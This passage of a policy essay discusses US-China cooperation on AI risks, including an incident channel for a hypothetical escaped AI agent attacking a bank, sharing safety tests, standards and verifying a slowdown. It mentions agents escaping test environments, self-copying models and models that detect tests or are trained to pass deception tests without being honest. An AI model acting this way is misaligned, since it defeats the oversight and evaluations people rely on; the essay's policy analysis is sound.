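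First, an official in Beijing has to decide whether to contact Washington. China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) reports that Sun wants the governments to name the responsible departments and clarify which incidents require notification. His colleague Zhou Bo wants clear conditions for making contact. Without such rules, an official on duty at night would probably wait for permission. Xiao describes a related "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who understand frontier AI mostly work in companies and universities, while officials have the power to act. The official on duty therefore also needs a way to reach an expert who can recognise an AI agent.

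Beijing then sends a warning. To be useful, it has to contain:

- when the attack began, and whether it is still going on
- what kind of system is under attack, and how serious the damage is
- server addresses, account names and samples of the agent's commands
- why investigators suspect an AI agent, and how sure they are
- what Beijing wants, such as help shutting down the servers
- whom to call back, and when to expect the next message

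American officials can use the server addresses to ask the cloud company who rented the machines. They can also ask AI developers whether any of their agents are missing. If a developer recognises the commands, it stops the agent, and American officials tell their Chinese counterparts what happened and whether copies may still be running elsewhere.

Both governments would be afraid of revealing too much. Beijing might not want to disclose which bank was involved, how far the intruder got, or how well China can trace attacks. It has some reason to worry, since Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, recommends talks partly because they help Americans learn about China's weaknesses. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes her as asking whether Americans want to lose the ability "to understand [their] vulnerabilities,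 much less how to exploit it".

Washington might want to keep secret an unreleased model or the flaw that let the agent out of its test environment. The developer would fear lawsuits. If an American intelligence agency had been using the same servers for something else, officials might not want anyone to examine them. And if the culprit was a criminal using a Chinese open-weight model, Beijing might regret calling, because the case would give Washington an argument for sanctions.

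The first warning can leave out the bank's name, the model's weights and the developer's training methods. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls this approach "selective sharing" in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He would begin with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and expand the arrangement over time.

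Prompt American help would do more than a denial to convince Beijing that the attack was an accident, because Chinese officials can check some of that help but can't check whether the denial is true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they see a 60% chance that the US government ordered the attack and a 40% chance that it was an accident, leaving criminals aside. A denial alone wouldn't change their estimate, because Washington would deny it either way. But if the servers are shut down within two hours and the developer hands over the agent's logs, and officials think there is a 90% chance of this after an accident but only a 20% chance after a deliberate attack, the probability that it was deliberate falls to 25% (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, against 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36).

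The two governments can exchange these six pieces of information whatever each thinks about superintelligence. An official who considers loss of control a fantasy still wants to stop the attack on the bank, while one who fears it also benefits from learning that an agent has escaped. They don't have to agree on whether the incident was an ordinary security failure or an early warning of something worse.

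The channel could fail in other ways. A government that was behind an attack could use friendly messages to gain time, so the bank should keep defending itself during the call. The missing agent's developer might take days to notice, as OpenAI did in July. A contact could still help in that case, because the foreign victim may see the agent before its owner does.

Participants in unofficial talks had proposed official early-warning channels before the September summit. One of them took a proposal to the Trump administration, but Olcott and colleagues reported no sign that it had made progress. The two governments announced their incident channel the following week, though the timing doesn't show that the proposal influenced them.

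### Could safety exchanges help a rival?

Many Americans fear that technical cooperation would make Chinese AI better as well as safer. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes how this could harm the United States if China became a stronger competitor, put slightly safer but still unreliable AI into weapons, or had a catastrophic accident that spread beyond its borders. The last two concerns suggest that a partly successful safety measure could be worse than none if it made people overconfident.

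It is hard to tell which evaluation methods are safe to share. To find out whether a model can hack into a power station, testers have to get the best possible performance out of it, and a developer could use the same techniques to build a better hacking tool. A developer that knows exactly how a deception test works can also train a model to pass it without making the model honest.

One reply is that Chinese researchers will discover most of these methods anyway. RAND partly agrees, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. A better reply is that the two sides can choose what to exchange. For example, they could explain how to build a secure test environment without sharing the test questions or the model's answers. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar suggestion at the Brookings discussion that China Daily reported. He thinks exchanges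 on loss-of-control tests, and on models that recognise when they are being tested, could improve safety without binding either country.

In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, Castro (2025) proposes a more ambitious form of cooperation, joint tests in which researchers deliberately probe models for misuse under strict protection for intellectual property. The researchers could send questions to a model through an ordinary interface, which would respect Cai's objection to inspecting weights and training data. They would learn less than an inspector with full access, particularly about whether a model behaves well only because it has detected the test.

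RAND considers non-technical topics less risky. The other side would learn very little about how to build AI from work on terminology, emergency contacts or exercises with invented scenarios, so the least demanding items on Xiao's list are also the easiest for American critics to accept.

### Who writes the rules?

The Chinese side fears that cooperation will mean obeying rules written in Washington. Cai lists model-evaluation systems and standards bodies among America's advantages, along with its chips and frontier models. If American laboratories develop most of the tests, other countries may come to define a safe model as one that passes them. A Chinese company could then lose foreign customers because it failed a test it had no part in designing.

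American officials have given her grounds for suspicion. According to Xiao, they have considered extra security reviews for Chinese AI models. Similarly, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally. When a safety finding leads straight to a ban, the other country has an obvious reason to share less.

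The two countries could reduce this problem by designing tests together and each running them on its own models. They could also ask a third country to host the work. But joint design helps China only if it sends people who can argue about the details. Otherwise other countries will write the rules, which is why Xiao's complaint that Beijing had published no agenda matters.

Cai's principle also bears on a proposal that some Chinese scientists support. The 2024 Beijing statement on red lines, which Andrew Yao and others signed, asked for international audits of countries' domestic rules. Cai objects to one country judging another, so she might accept an audit run by an international body, though she would still have to decide how much the auditors could see.

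### When does cooperation need verification?

A joint slowdown needs verification even if both governments sincerely fear losing control of AI. Suppose each government values a joint slowdown at 3, racing alone at 2, both racing at 1, and slowing down alone at 0. If a government believes the other will keep its promise with probability *p*, it can expect 3*p* from slowing down and 1 + *p* from racing, so slowing down is better only if *p* is more than one half. If each government sees only a 40% chance that the other will keep its promise, both will race, even if they agree completely about the danger.

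Reliable inspections could raise that probability, but they wouldn't be enough to stop a government that valued winning the race more than a joint slowdown from cheating. If racing alone is worth 4, that government gains by cheating whatever the other does, so the agreement would also need a penalty or a way for the other side to catch up quickly. How a government ranks long-term risk therefore matters much more for a slowdown than for the bank.

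The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that both governments are wrong to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose technology and the two countries as competing over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. It also thinks China would benefit if everyone else were slowed down while China tried to speed up. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, likewise told the Brookings audience that arms control isn't a suitable framework yet. He cited different perceptions of risk and a lack of data, and would rather discuss standards and guidelines.

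The argument about counting is only partly convincing. Nobody can count copies of a program, but chips and data centres are physical objects, and Washington's November rule on overseas data centres already depends on measuring computing power. It is harder to know what the chips are doing, because a data centre training a forbidden model may look much like one running a chatbot for customers from outside. To tell them apart, inspectors might need access to records that Cai doesn't want them to see, and American companies would probably object too.

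Some Americans want to start on this problem before anyone agrees to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to draft guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. The Center for American Progress, another think tank, warned before the September summit that important groups might ignore the idea until one or both governments treated it as at least possible. Preparing would require much less of both governments than slowing down, and it would give them the option to slow down later if a serious accident changed their minds.

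Other forms of cooperation need little or no verification because a broken promise would do little harm. If China shares a poor test, American researchers can try it and discard it. If it sends a false warning about a bank, American officials waste a night responding. Neither government can check whether the other is keeping the 2024 agreement, but each has a reason to keep it, because secretly letting a machine launch its nuclear weapons would endanger its own country first.

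The Carnegie Endowment calls the least demanding approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country reduces risks for its own security, whatever the other does, and uses talks to make those efforts more effective. For instance, China would benefit from requiring developers to report any model that copied itself without permission, even if the United States had no such rule. The approach works less well for a precaution that delays progress by months, because each government would want to know whether the other was taking it too.
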